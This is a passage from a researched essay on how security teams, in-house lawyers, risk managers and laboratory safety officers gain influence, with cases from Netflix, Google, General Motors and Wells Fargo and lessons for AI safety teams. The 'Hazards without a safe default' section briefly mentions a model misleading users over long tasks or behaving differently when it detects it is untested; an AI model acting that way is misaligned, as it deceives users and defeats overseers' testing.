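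Some of Netflix's defaults left engineers less choice. Chan described one, called Repokid, in Heavybit's podcast interview *Developer Empathy with Jason Chan of Netflix*. Every new application received a standard set of permissions on Amazon's cloud. Repokid tracked which ones the application used and removed the rest after notifying its owners. Chan said there was "really no basis for appeal" against losing an unused permission, although an owner who needed one once a quarter could have it back. He said engineers seldom had to reverse a removal. McPeak, another Netflix security engineer, said the company automated this because developers in a hurry tend to ask for every permission at once, and a central gatekeeper working out each application's needs by hand would slow everyone down.

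Repokid wasn't the team's first attempt at the problem, and other projects failed outright. Thomas mentions a secure data storage service that failed because it did not solve the problem developers had, and an anomaly detection system "that we built because we could". When engineers are free to ignore a tool, its makers learn fairly quickly if they have misjudged what engineers need, whereas a review gate can survive for years without being useful to anyone because people have to use it.

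### What Netflix's defaults missed

Behrens and Kanekar's team reviewed every critical vulnerability that Netflix had found in three years and concluded that 20% would have been less serious if the applications had used the paved road's authentication. Scanning third-party code could have prevented or detected another 12%. Neither automation nor self-service would have found 32%. The summary does not account for the remaining 36%, and the people who built the tools made these judgements in hindsight. The figures are still useful, because the team reported them despite having good reason to want the first to be higher and the third to be lower.

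A more favourable sign in the same talk was that Netflix had spent only 33% of what it had expected to on rewards for outsiders who reported flaws. That could mean there were fewer flaws to report, that fewer people were looking, or that the industry norms used to set the budget were wrong for Netflix.

The security team formed long partnerships with product teams to address the flaws that tools miss. Security staff studied all of a product team's applications, which could number 100 or more, combined every security group's requests into one ranked list, and met the team every month or fortnight. They chose partners based partly on how much was at stake and partly on the team's willingness, so a reluctant team with risky software could avoid close attention for some time. Netflix later acknowledged, in an account summarised by tl;dr sec, that each partnership had worked differently. It had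 also learned from interviews with engineers that written self-service guidance "doesn't stand on its own".

Chan has said that in late 2011 and early 2012 he chose not to report a common type of vulnerability to Netflix's engineers. They had written secrets such as database passwords into their code, but he had no supported fix to offer and expected each team to invent its own insecure solution. His team first extended its encryption tool to store secrets, then persuaded developers to adopt it, and only after that began formal campaigns to alert them to the problem.

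He was probably right that this produced better fixes, since a list of faults without a remedy had already failed at Netflix. But for a time the security team knew of weaknesses and chose not to tell the people responsible for the code, partly to keep a good relationship with them. The delay was tolerable because the remedy was ordinary engineering. If nobody had known how to build a remedy, the same policy would have left the engineers uninformed indefinitely.

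### Google and flaws that are hard to write

Google went further by changing its engineers' tools to make certain flaws hard to write. Christoph Kern, a security engineer there, describes the method in several papers, and one of his main examples is cross-site scripting. This flaw occurs when a website puts text from one user into a page without first making it harmless. If the text contains code, another visitor's browser runs it, and the attacker can act in that visitor's name. A large application may insert text into pages in thousands of places, and a mistake in any one of them is enough to create the flaw.

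A reviewer could try to trace the text back from each of those places. Kern's method makes most of that work unnecessary. The functions that write to a page accept only values of a special type that marks text as safe to display. Only a few functions can produce values of that type, and experts check them carefully. If a programmer passes in ordinary text, the compiler rejects the program. Security staff need to examine only the trusted functions and any exceptions, however large the application grows. Google has used the same idea to stop attackers from inserting commands into database queries.

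This is still a kind of gate, because the code will not compile. But the engineer gets a consistent answer within seconds, along with a safe function to use instead. Nobody has to decide whether to trust the engineer or whether an upcoming launch justifies an exception.

Google has published detailed figures for a similar change in Android. Much of Android is written in C and C++, languages that let a program read or write memory it should not touch, as in the buffer overflow behind Code Red. Google introduced Rust, which offers similar control over the machine but has a compiler that rejects most code that could misuse memory. Google used Rust mainly for new and actively developed code and left much of the old code in place. In the first three quarters of 2025, its engineers added slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, net of deletions.

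Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). They made up more than 70% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. Because the count fell too, the smaller share is not only a result of researchers finding more flaws of other kinds. Google was adding other protections over the same years, so Rust is probably not the only cause of the decline.

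Vander Stoep also estimates the rate of such flaws in each language. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust and one known potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million. He calls this a reduction of more than 1,000 times. A rate based on one case is very uncertain, and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer code. But even if there were five undiscovered flaws for every known one, Rust's rate would be about 1.2 per million lines, still more than 800 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

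The one case was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a component that reads images. Google found it before release. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" when it needs to do something the compiler can't verify, and about 4% of Android's Rust is marked this way. Rust alone would have let this flaw through, but an older safeguard was also in place. Android's memory allocator, the program that hands out memory, had put protected areas around the affected block, so an overflow would have caused a crash instead of letting an attacker in. Google then found that its crash reports did not make the cause clear, which had slowed the response.

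The figures on speed matter as much for the argument about gates. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Android developers, many of whom write both languages:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before approval | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Rollbacks, when engineers undo a change, for medium and large changes | About a quarter of the rate |

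He concludes that the safer path is now also the faster one, as a paved road needs to be. Google has better evidence for this than Netflix published about its gateway. Google's comparison was not an experiment, though. Engineers may choose Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ for changes to old code that much else depends on, where a small change can go wrong in many ways. Rust's advantage in review time also grew between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributes to the team's increasing experience with the language. A team new to Rust might therefore be slower at first.

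Both companies moved much of the security work into tools, but every one of these changes still went through code review, in which an engineer's ordinary colleagues read a change before it takes effect.

### Surveys of external approval

DORA, a research programme that Google Cloud publishes, has compared review by colleagues with approval from outside the team, using data from many organisations. Each year it surveys people who build and run software about how they work and how well it goes. A common form of outside approval is a change advisory board, a committee that meets to approve changes before they reach live systems.

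*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported that organisations with external approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. It found no correlation between external approval and the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause problems needing a fix. The passage, quoted by both sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness* and Vinta Software, concludes that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

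DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports similar results from its 2019 survey and suggests why a heavy process might be harmful. When approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to break something and make the cause harder to find. Managers respond to the failure by requiring more approvals, and the batches grow again. DORA recommends having a colleague review each change, running automated tests on everything, and giving closer scrutiny to the changes most likely to cause harm. It also found that organisations performed better when people understood the existing approval process.

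Kosli, a software company with a commercial interest in replacing the boards, quotes a finding by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed and that some rejected none during 2019. These approvals may often be rubber-stamping, but a board that everyone takes seriously would also reject very little, because teams would fix their changes or withdraw them before the meeting. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the teams did beforehand.

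The survey results have a related weakness, because they only show which practices occur together, and organisations do not adopt approval boards at random. Suppose one company has simple, modern software and no board, and 10% of its changes fail. Another has an old, fragile system in which 20% would fail, but its board catches half of the bad changes, so 10% fail there too. A survey of such companies would find no relationship between boards and failures, even though the board halved failures at the second. The causation could also run the other way for speed, since a company with slow releases and a history of outages is more likely to set up a board.

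The measure may also count a change that takes a website down for ten minutes the same as one that exposes every customer's records. A specialist gate exists mostly to prevent the second kind of failure, which is rare enough that most respondents would have none to report in a given year. Change boards also tend to be general committees at some distance from the work, and they have little in common with the testers in Microsoft's Final Security Review.

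Given the surveys, anyone who claims that sending every change to a committee makes software more reliable needs to provide evidence. *The New Change Management*, based on separate research by the analyst firm Forrester, found no correlation between that practice and better availability, business results or failure rates. But it found that effective change management as a whole was strongly correlated with better availability, and it criticised firms for applying heavy procedures to low-risk changes. These findings support sorting changes by risk, as Meta later tried to do with its product launches, and still allow for a strict gate on the few that could do serious damage.

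### Hazards without a safe default

Rust works because computer scientists can define exactly what it means for a program to misuse memory, and a compiler can check most code against that definition. Cross-site scripting and missing logins are also well understood. Each of these flaws had appeared thousands of times before anyone built a safer default, so engineers knew what to prevent and could tell whether the default worked.

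Safer defaults can address some AI safety risks. A company can start every training run without internet access, or require a user's approval before a model deletes a file, and engineers can test whether the restriction holds. But nobody has an equivalent rule to stop a model from misleading its users over a long task, or from behaving differently when it can tell that no one is testing it. Researchers disagree about how to measure these behaviors, and a new model may fail in a way that no existing test covers. A team that built a default for these hazards today would have to guess what to exclude.

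Netflix's reviewers faced a milder version of this. Their tools would have missed a third of critical flaws, but the reviewers could recognise those flaws once someone pointed them out. A safety team looking at a strange result from a new model may not yet know whether it is a flaw. It needs time to find out, and a self-service route can provide that time only by taking over enough of the team's routine work.

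## In-house lawyers and compliance officers as partners and guardians

In-house lawyers also have to judge cases that no tool can settle. An executive may ask whether a plan is legal when the law is unclear, or how it would look if it became public, and usually wants an answer soon. The lawyer draws a salary from the company whose plans they judge, and spends most of the day helping those plans succeed.

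Ben Heineman spent nearly 20 years at General Electric, most of them as general counsel, the company's top lawyer. In *Caught in the Middle*, Heineman (2007) argued that an in-house lawyer must be both a partner to the business and a guardian of the company's integrity and reputation. As a partner, the lawyer negotiates deals, simplifies contracts and joins in business decisions. As a guardian, the lawyer works for the corporation and may have to oppose the executives who run it. He thought each role helped the other, because executives were more willing to hear about limits from a lawyer they had seen get things done.

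When a plan was plainly illegal, such as dividing a market with a competitor, he said no at once. Most questions were less clear, so he offered several options that he considered lawful but that carried different legal, ethical and reputational risks. He then recommended one and defended it. He admitted that this took "guts", since chief executives are usually in a hurry and the other people in the room may side with them.

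John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, had argued that inside lawyers would ultimately fail as guardians because business leaders could put pressure on them and punish them. Heineman replied that they could succeed under certain conditions:

- The general counsel meets the board or its audit committee alone, on a regular schedule. If the lawyer had to ask for a special meeting, the chief executive might see it as disloyal.
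- The board helps to choose the general counsel, and one of its members interviews the final candidate. If the general counsel and the chief executive fall out beyond repair, the board arranges a departure that protects the lawyer's reputation and finances.
- The general counsel has a major say in the pay, share awards and promotion of lawyers who work in the business divisions.
- Those lawyers must report serious concerns to the general counsel, including ethical and reputational ones. Heineman considered repeated failure to do so a firing offence.

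He never had to fire anyone for this at General Electric, but he did cut the pay of a few lawyers. He had inherited most of them, and they were loyal to their division heads. He also tried to make reporting easier on the lawyers who did it. When a lawyer brought him a serious matter, he gave the lawyer and the division head a short time to tell the chief executive themselves.

The conditions depend heavily on a good board. If the chief executive is the problem, the general counsel can go to the directors, but Heineman expected that the lawyer would usually be the one to leave. If the board is bad too, the lawyer may have to resign and give up unvested shares. Heineman acknowledged that Coffee might accuse him of defining away the problem of independence. The criticism has some merit, because a lawyer with an honest chief executive and a strong board needs much less protection than one without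 them.

### Cops, counsel and entrepreneurs

Heineman was describing an ideal, and other lawyers saw their jobs differently. For *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs* (2000), the sociologists Nelson and Nielsen interviewed 86 people at 46 large American companies and financial institutions. They concentrated their analysis on 42 in-house lawyers at 22 companies and sorted them into three roles.

| Role | How the lawyer works | Share of the 42 lawyers |
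|---|---|---:|
| Cop | Polices the business, gives only legal advice and can go over managers' heads | 17% |
| Counsel | Mixes legal advice with business and ethical judgement | 50% |
| Entrepreneur | Puts business goals first and promotes legal work as a source of profit | 33% |

These shares are rough because "counsel" was the default for anyone who did not clearly fit another role, the sample was not random, and many lawyers changed roles with the situation. But the interviews give a good idea of the drawbacks of each role.

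Lawyers who acted as cops risked executives no longer showing them their work. One said that if his staff came across as police, executives would go elsewhere or "operate in the dark without lawyers". Others complained of forum shopping, in which an executive takes a project to whichever company lawyer is least likely to object. Chan worried about the same kind of bypass at Netflix, although an executive who forum shops still gets a lawyer's approval.

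The role could also damage a career. One entrepreneur said that an older colleague, Bill, had been the company's conscience, which had made him "quite unpopular". Senior management never considered Bill for a post that would naturally have gone to him. The entrepreneur, who disliked dealing with criminal investigations or anything else "negative", had risen to one of the top two legal positions. A company that promotes people this way may end up with a very influential lawyer who doesn't want to hear about wrongdoing.

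Almost every lawyer could imagine going over management's head to stop a deal, but few could remember doing it. Half said that business people usually made the final decision on whether to take a legal risk. Several thought their companies were very ethical, so perhaps they rarely needed to stop anything. But one said that in his company "it's a no-no to say no", so pressure not to refuse might also explain why few had stopped a deal.

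Some in-house lawyers had more influence than their formal authority suggested. A bank's general counsel said he made decisions himself and then got executives to go along with them, sometimes by letting them think the idea was their own. He admitted this could involve deception. This approach gave him real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, but he would probably lose it if the executives found out. He was also the bank's chief compliance officer, and part of his job was persuading regulators that something they considered a violation was not one.

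Where lawyers sit in the company affects what they hear and how freely they can respond. A lawyer in a central department said he sometimes had to "hunt down and chase and spy on" executives to keep them in line. Lawyers placed inside business units heard about doubtful plans earlier, but faced more pressure to agree with their colleagues.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

Hearing about a problem is not enough if nobody feels responsible for acting on it. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small General Motors cars could slip out of position while someone was driving, which stalled the engine and could keep the airbags from inflating in a crash. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reported that a Cobalt had stalled on a company test track as early as 2004, when the driver's knee touched the key fob. General Motors admitted that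 the switches had caused more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths, yet for 11 years nobody inside the company saw them as a safety problem.

*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a review committee at the company with engineers from different vehicle systems, who were supposed to recognise when a fault in one part affected others.

Its lawyers learned about the switch through claims from people who had been in crashes. They had accident reports and outside investigators' conclusions. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that the lawyers did not heed warnings that the company might have to pay punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant.

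According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, lawyers who knew the cases asked why there had been no recall. They learned that the engineering department was "acutely aware" of the issue and was doing everything it could. Valukas criticized the lawyers for failing to give the investigation any urgency and for handling the matter as "business as usual", without alerting the general counsel, Michael Millikin. He did not accuse them of helping with a cover-up.

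Millikin told a Senate committee that he first heard of the defect in February 2014 (*Testimony of Michael P. Millikin*). He said some lawyers "didn't do their jobs" and had since left the company.

How those jobs were set up helps explain why the warning stopped with them. ACC Docket, a journal for in-house lawyers, pointed out that the lawyers sat on committees whose main purpose was to value claims and forecast settlements. Some members thought they should also look for trends that might indicate a safety problem, but others did not. A lawyer could therefore assess a claim correctly, settle it for a reasonable sum and close the file without asking whether other cars would fail the same way. Lawyers who pressed for a recall would also have had to challenge engineers on engineering questions.

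ACC Docket doubted that Valukas had proved either that a trend existed or that the lawyers could have detected it. As a journal for their profession, it may have been inclined to defend them, but hindsight does make patterns look more obvious than they were. The lawyers' question about a recall is better evidence against them. When they asked why there had been no recall, they had already seen that one might be necessary, yet they accepted an answer that gave no date or decision.

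Valukas also had a conflict of interest, because he chaired Jenner & Block, a law firm that already worked for General Motors, and the company's chief executive and board hired him to investigate. According to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*, the board said he had confirmed that the chief executive and Millikin had not known about the defect earlier. His client would have hoped for that finding, though it may well be true.

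### Wells Fargo and the risk officer who reported to the business

At the American bank Wells Fargo, the risk officer closest to the sales misconduct worked for the executive responsible for it. Employees of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, had to meet high sales goals. The division's leaders called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Under this pressure, some employees sold customers products they did not need or opened accounts without permission. The bank fired about 5,300 people for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016.

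According to the 2017 *Sales Practices Investigation Report* by Wells Fargo's independent directors, Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer for Carrie Tolstedt's division, reported to Tolstedt. Russ Anderson had only a secondary, "dotted-line" relationship with the bank's central risk staff. Michael Loughlin, the bank's chief risk officer, could not order the division to change anything and was left trying to "cajole and persuade" Tolstedt.

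In 2012 a regional leader named Lisa Stevens told Loughlin that the sales goals were unrealistic. That September he called the division before a committee of senior managers, but its presentation used a lot of jargon and few figures. After Loughlin spoke at a meeting of Stevens's managers, Tolstedt told Stevens to stop talking to him. Loughlin told Stevens that the instruction was "ridiculous". But he postponed a presentation on staff turnover by the division's head of human resources, whom he had invited, after Tolstedt objected. The presentation, given the following June, showed that about 42% of branch and call-centre staff had left in 2012.

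Access to the board is of limited use to a risk officer who depends on the business for the facts. Loughlin had the right to take problems to the chief executive and the board, but managers did not identify sales practices to the board as a "noteworthy risk" until February 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had written about them.

Russ Anderson controlled many of those facts. She told the head of corporate security that his reporting made the problem sound "so much worse than it is". She also preferred to give some information verbally because regulators could review the slides. In 2015 she challenged figures on how many employees the bank had fired, and a report to the board's risk committee omitted the total, which the committee had requested. The report mentioned 230 firings, though the division had fired 1,327 people for sales violations in 2014 alone.

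She did help improve the division's systems for detecting misconduct. Those systems caught employees who broke the rules, and managers fired them while keeping the goals that encouraged the behaviour. When John Stumpf, the chief executive, learned that the bank fired about 1% of the division's employees each year for these violations, he took it as reassurance that the other 99% were doing their jobs correctly. Some risk managers elsewhere have gained influence by building tools, but at Wells Fargo better detection mostly gave the bank more individuals to blame.

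The directors concluded that risk staff should report to the centre. The bank moved 4,100 of them out of the business units in 2016 and planned to move 1,100 more in 2017. This would make it harder for a division to filter bad news. Reporting lines have raised similar concerns in aerospace. But some people at the centre had deferred too. The chief operational risk officer, who did not report to Tolstedt, knew of roughly 1,000 firings a year and thought the number was low. Lawyers in the employment section saw the scale and causes of the misconduct and tried to address it. The senior lawyers concentrated on separate legal problems and the cost of particular lawsuits, much as the lawyers at General Motors had done.

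The directors also had an interest in how people understood the scandal. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, criticised them for largely ignoring the board's own part in it. Tolstedt declined an interview on her lawyers' advice, so her side is missing. Still, the account of how her division restricted information rests partly on emails from the time, which makes it more reliable than one based on recollections alone.

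### Does executive rank make lawyers better guardians?

Two scandals cannot show how lawyers usually behave. *Executive Lawyers* (Morse, Wang and Wu, 2016) uses data from many corporations, 44% of which had a lawyer among their executives. It first uses a fixed-effects model to estimate how much of the variation in an outcome is associated with the particular person in a job. By this measure, lawyers were half as important as chief executives in explaining differences in compliance, monitoring and business development.

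They then estimated the effect of hiring a lawyer as an executive, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose two groups of companies each average eight breaches a year. Breaches fall to three in the group that hires lawyers as executives and to six in the other, perhaps because regulation has become stricter. The method assumes that breaches in the first group would also have fallen to six without the lawyers, so it attributes the further drop from six to three, a 50% reduction, to them. Morse and colleagues found reductions of 50% in compliance breaches and 32% in monitoring breaches.

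Tying lawyers' pay to the share price appeared to undo much of the benefit. An earlier draft, *Executive Gatekeepers* (2015), studied "delta", which measures how much an executive's wealth changes with the company's share price. When a lawyer's delta was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between executives, the lawyer's effect in preventing securities fraud fell by at least two-thirds. This is plausible, because such pay rewards lawyers for spending time on strategy and gives them a reason not to find anything that would lower the share price.

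It is harder to be sure that the hiring or the pay caused these differences. A company might recruit a senior lawyer after a scandal while also replacing its chief executive and tightening its controls. Breaches would probably fall whoever took the legal job. If the hire followed an unusually bad year, breaches might also fall simply because the next year was more typical.

Pay has a similar problem. A fast-growing company may pay its executives mostly in shares and also have more opportunities for fraud. The draft tried to separate the effect of pay from the effect of those opportunities using sociological research about professionals with dual loyalties. That works only if whatever the researchers used to identify those loyalties has no other connection with fraud at the company.

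Researchers can also count only the breaches that come to light. A good lawyer might make a company look worse by uncovering more of them, while a captured one might help hide them. In 2012, before the newspaper articles and lawsuits, such data might have shown few breaches at Wells Fargo.

### Captured inside or uninformed outside

The evidence on pay supports Coffee's objection. A lawyer who attends the executives' meetings and shares their rewards may come to see a risk as they do without noticing the change. Russ Anderson did not have to be corrupt to play down the firings. The directors thought she and Tolstedt probably wanted to deal with the problem on their own terms.

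Those who favour partnership reply that a lawyer left out of meetings hears of problems too late, after the company has signed the contract or sold the car. The lower breach rates at companies with executive lawyers fit this argument, since rank gets a lawyer into more meetings. Outside lawyers are also less independent than they may appear. Heineman complained that many were afraid that asking hard questions would lose them a client. Sung Hui Kim's review of the research, *Do Lawyers Make Good Gatekeepers?* (2021), found limited evidence that outside lawyers may do less than general counsel to press clients to obey the law. Kim called general counsel "effective (albeit conflicted) gatekeepers", in a passage quoted in *Professor Asks The Wrong Question About Lawyers' Role*. They seemed willing to stop serious illegality but tolerated a good deal of aggressive and perhaps unethical conduct.

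On balance, the evidence favours having the specialist present when the business makes decisions, and having someone outside the business decide the specialist's pay and promotion. Wells Fargo's risk officer had that access without that protection. General Motors' lawyers had information that others lacked, but their job did not clearly require them to use it to prevent further crashes.

### What an AI safety team can borrow

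A company can give an AI safety team most of Heineman's conditions without a change in the law. The head of safety can meet the board alone every quarter, and the board can require its approval for their dismissal. The head of safety can also decide the pay and promotions of safety researchers who work with product teams. The research on delta suggests that these researchers' pay should depend less on the share price, which would be a real sacrifice at a company whose value is rising quickly.

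Wells Fargo's experience also suggests that basic figures, such as the number of serious incidents, should go to the board without passing through the product organisation. General Motors' experience suggests that someone should be responsible for comparing incidents across models, because a researcher who patches one failure and closes the report can miss a pattern, just as a lawyer who settles one claim can.

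Other protections depend on the lawyer's profession. Lawyers need a licence to practise, and can lose it for serious misconduct. Their professional duty is to the corporation, even when an executive wants something else. In the United States, lawyers who represent a company before the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, must report evidence of serious legal violations to the company's general counsel. If the chief executive and board ignore a report of serious illegality, some rules allow the lawyer to tell outside authorities. An AI safety researcher may have some protection as a whistleblower, but has no licence to lose, and so cannot tell a manager that approving a dangerous model would end the researcher's career.

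Legal duties can also cause problems. Critics cited in The Regulatory Review's *Erroneous Legal Advice as a Corporate Asset* argue that the reporting rules give lawyers too little protection, so lawyers have a reason to avoid learning about fraud. Privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential, encourages executives to speak frankly, but it can also prevent the lawyer from telling a regulator about clearly unethical but legal conduct. A safety team lacks this privilege, so its candid written warnings may later appear in a lawsuit, and executives may prefer not to have them in writing.

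Lawyers also have the advantage that the law exists outside the company. In *The Inside Counsel Revolution* (2016), Heineman gave "Is it legal?" as the lawyer's first question. One lawyer whom Nelson and Nielsen classed as a "cop" said he could not forbid executives to do anything, but he could tell them that they would go to prison and have no defence. A safety researcher worried that a model misleads its users can seldom point to a law that clear. The nearest substitute is a launch-blocking criterion, which the company can usually change.

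## Field studies of risk managers, laboratory safety officers and AI ethics staff

Many specialists can say only that a plan seems risky, whereas a lawyer can sometimes tell an executive that it is illegal. The manager who gets the warning also has a deadline and several other people's opinions to consider. A few researchers have spent months or years with such specialists, or interviewed them at length, to find out how they get people to listen.

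### Toolmaking in two British banks

*How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) followed risk managers at two banks in Britain for five years. A shorter account, *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013), calls the banks Saxon and Anglo. The two risk groups had the same influence in theory, but Saxon's group took part in important work throughout the bank, while few people at Anglo noticed the risk group outside its specialities.

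Much of the difference lay in what the researchers call toolmaking, which means adopting, using and reworking tools. These were mostly documents and procedures, such as a quarterly risk report. Saxon's risk managers constantly looked for issues they might be able to contribute to, then built tools to bring their expertise to the people making the decisions. They included business managers' insights and made sure everyone could understand the findings. Anglo's risk managers did only some of this well.

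*Do they look to you?* (2013), a summary of the research, describes how one risk group introduced templates for scenario planning, in which managers work out how their division would cope with various possible futures. The group gave divisional managers early versions to discuss with their senior staff. The managers sent back comments and could see their influence on the final templates, and people are less likely to ignore a form they helped to write.

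Saxon's risk managers kept control of how the tools were designed and introduced, but they no longer decided alone what belonged in them. They also gave up some of the protection of technical language, since a manager who understands a risk report can dispute it. Another danger is that a tool becomes so easy to use that nobody needs its makers. According to the summary, experts who want to stay influential should keep helping others use their tools.

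The two banks may have differed in more than their risk managers' skills. Saxon's executives, for instance, may have been more interested in risk. Mikes and colleagues accept that an expert's role has to fit the organisation's strategy and structure. They also measured success by influence, but a risk group could influence every major decision and still give bad advice.

### Risk officers who did without rank

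In *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer*, Mikes (2014) studied two people who gained influence with very small teams. She carried out 25 interviews at Electroworks, a Canadian power utility, starting in 2008, and 44 at Magic Toys, a family-owned toymaker, starting in 2010.

Electroworks' board wanted a risk management programme because the company planned to list on the stock exchange. It hired four consulting firms in succession. According to the man who later became risk officer, each charged a quarter of a million dollars and delivered a nice report, and then nothing happened. The chief executive and finance chief eventually gave the job to the head of internal audit, whom Mikes calls Robert Lewis. Lewis knew little about running a power company.

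With a team of two, Lewis held workshops at which managers voted anonymously on how likely each risk was, how much damage it would do and how well the company controlled it. They discussed the results and voted again until they agreed. His team also worked with the investment planning department on a template for budget requests, which required engineers to estimate a project's cost and the severity of the risk it would reduce. The company ranked projects by a "bang for the buck" index, calculated by dividing the reduction in risk by the cost.

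In an invented example, replacing an old transformer costs $2 million and removes 60 points of risk, or 30 points per million dollars. Cutting back trees near power lines costs $500,000 and removes 25 points, or 50 per million. Cutting back the trees therefore ranks first, even though the transformer is the bigger risk. An engineer who wants the transformer now has to argue in terms of risk, even when Lewis is not present.

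By 2004 the engineers and senior managers were so used to the method that Electroworks closed the investment department, which had been challenging the engineers' estimates. Mikes treats the closure as a sign that people had absorbed the method, and it probably was, but it also removed a check on engineers who had an obvious reason to rate the risks of their own projects highly.

At Magic Toys, Carl Hirschman (also a pseudonym) refused the job because he expected it to be all compliance. He accepted once the finance chief agreed that he could concentrate on strategy. Other departments already handled currency, workplace safety and computer security, so he left those alone and took on strategic risks, which nobody was managing systematically. His first scenario exercise, in 2009, failed, but from 2010 scenario planning was a regular part of the company's work.

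Both companies later moved the risk officer one or two levels further from the chief executive, and Mikes found that this did not reduce either man's influence. Neither had asked for more authority or a bigger budget. This is good evidence that a specialist can have influence without a veto, though Mikes chose to write about two risk officers who had succeeded. Both also had some backing from their boards, which had asked for risk management, and from 2004 Lewis presented his findings to Electroworks' whole board, whatever his rank.

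Lewis's two jobs made it hard for him to be independent. In a risk workshop he needed managers to be frank about weak controls, but as head of audit he might later have to report those same weaknesses. He kept the workshop records away from the auditors, and at meetings he wore a baseball cap labelled with the job he was doing. The cap would have reminded people which role he was in, but he still knew what he had heard in the other one. An AI safety researcher who helps a product team in March and reviews its launch in June is in much the same position.

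Tools can also be useful before anyone agrees on what they measure. *Toolmaking in Risk Management* studies two risk managers in Canadian organisations where failures have especially serious consequences. They built a "risk appetite radar" to bring several values at risk into decisions, while their profession was still confused about what "risk appetite" meant. They developed the tool partly by trial and error, and it became established locally. This is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to measure whether a model misleads its users, but colleagues can also get used to a score that measures very little.

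### Waste collection and authority in university laboratories

In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2015) compared two groups of safety officers at a large American research university. Biosafety officers oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological materials, and health physicists oversaw radioactive materials. The groups had similar expertise and the same formal right to give instructions. Because 71 laboratories used both kinds of material, Huising could see how the same scientists responded to each group. She shadowed the officers five days a week for four months, then returned several days a month for 22 months. She also conducted 61 interviews and recorded 95 informal conversations.

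The groups had divided up their work differently from the start, mostly because their founders had different preferences. The biosafety officers reviewed research plans, trained scientists and inspected each laboratory once a year. They left waste, supplies and spills to contractors, other departments and the laboratories themselves. The health physicists did all the work themselves, including the routine tasks. At least once every two weeks they checked each laboratory with a Geiger counter and took wipe samples from the floors and sinks. They also delivered containers and took away the waste. Huising calls this "scut work", a hospital term for menial tasks that someone less qualified could do.

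The health physicists learned things on their visits that they could not have learned from forms. One, who had worked there for 40 years, went more often to laboratories where people seemed tense, because he thought scientists close to a discovery or a publication made more mistakes. The biosafety officers read the scientists' papers and tried to talk to them as peers. But one officer gave the wrong answer when a student asked where to put a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material, a common problem in practice.

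The health physicists also earned favours by doing menial work. At one meeting, professors and administrators spent 70 minutes learning that they would have to hire expensive outside technicians to move several laboratories' chemical and biological materials. A health physicist then said that his own team would move the radioactive material, and that he could explain how in under five minutes. He told them he could help only if the laboratories stopped using the material two days before the move. One of the professors was much more welcoming to him afterwards. His condition was a minor form of gatekeeping, and the scientists accepted it easily because it came with an offer to do the work.

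When a health physicist found a contaminated needle in the wrong container, the researcher complained that the training had been confusing. He listened, told her to sort out the waste, left her the right supplies and arranged for his group to retrain the whole laboratory within a week. Management never heard about the mistake. The biosafety officers usually found such mistakes at the annual inspection and formally reprimanded people who often did not know what they should have done.

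The difference began to matter after the US Environmental Protection Agency inspected the university in 1999 and found that nobody could identify the university's procedures for complying with the rules. The university agreed to create a management system and hired coordinators and managers, to whom scientists could take complaints. During Huising's fieldwork, scientists raised seven complaints about the health physicists, who settled all of them in the laboratories. Scientists raised 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, and 11 of those went to managers.

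Health physicists and biosafety officers both enforced a rule that laboratory doors must stay closed. Scientists hated it because they went in and out all day with their hands full. The health physicists sympathised but insisted, and came back over the next few days to check, while the biosafety officers reprimanded people once a year. When managers asked which regulation required closed doors, the biosafety officers had to admit that none did, and the university dropped their rule. Managers also made the biosafety officers write down much of their advice as standard procedures so that departments could take over much of the oversight. They gave the disposal of biological needles and broken glass to the health physicists, along with extra staff and money to do it.

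The health physicists and the biosafety officers both had formal authority, but it did little for the biosafety officers, whom scientists rarely saw. Huising studied which group kept control of its work, and she does not show that the health physicists made the laboratories safer. Before the reform, neither approach had led to more recorded accidents or failures than the other. Some scientists argued that having to open doors while carrying chemicals made spills more likely. If they were right, the laboratories where the biosafety officers lost became safer, while the health physicists were able to keep a bad rule in place because they got along well with scientists.

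Settling everything in private also made it harder to notice when the same mistake occurred in ten laboratories. General Motors' lawyers missed a pattern in their crash claims in the same way. One health physicist counted it as an advantage that "there is no record" of a problem he fixed himself, and the lack of a record did let scientists admit mistakes without embarrassment. The health physicists also kept much of their knowledge in their heads, so their success only partly addressed the inspectors' original concern.

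The approach also takes a lot of labour. The health physicists covered well over 100 laboratories, which at one visit every two weeks comes to more than 2,600 visits a year. The university was willing to pay for that, but a company growing as fast as Netflix did might not be, and would then have to choose which teams to visit in person.

### AI ethics staff who have to persuade

The health physicists could also rely on licensing, because no laboratory could use radioactive material without a licence. AI ethics staff at technology companies have often had nothing comparable.

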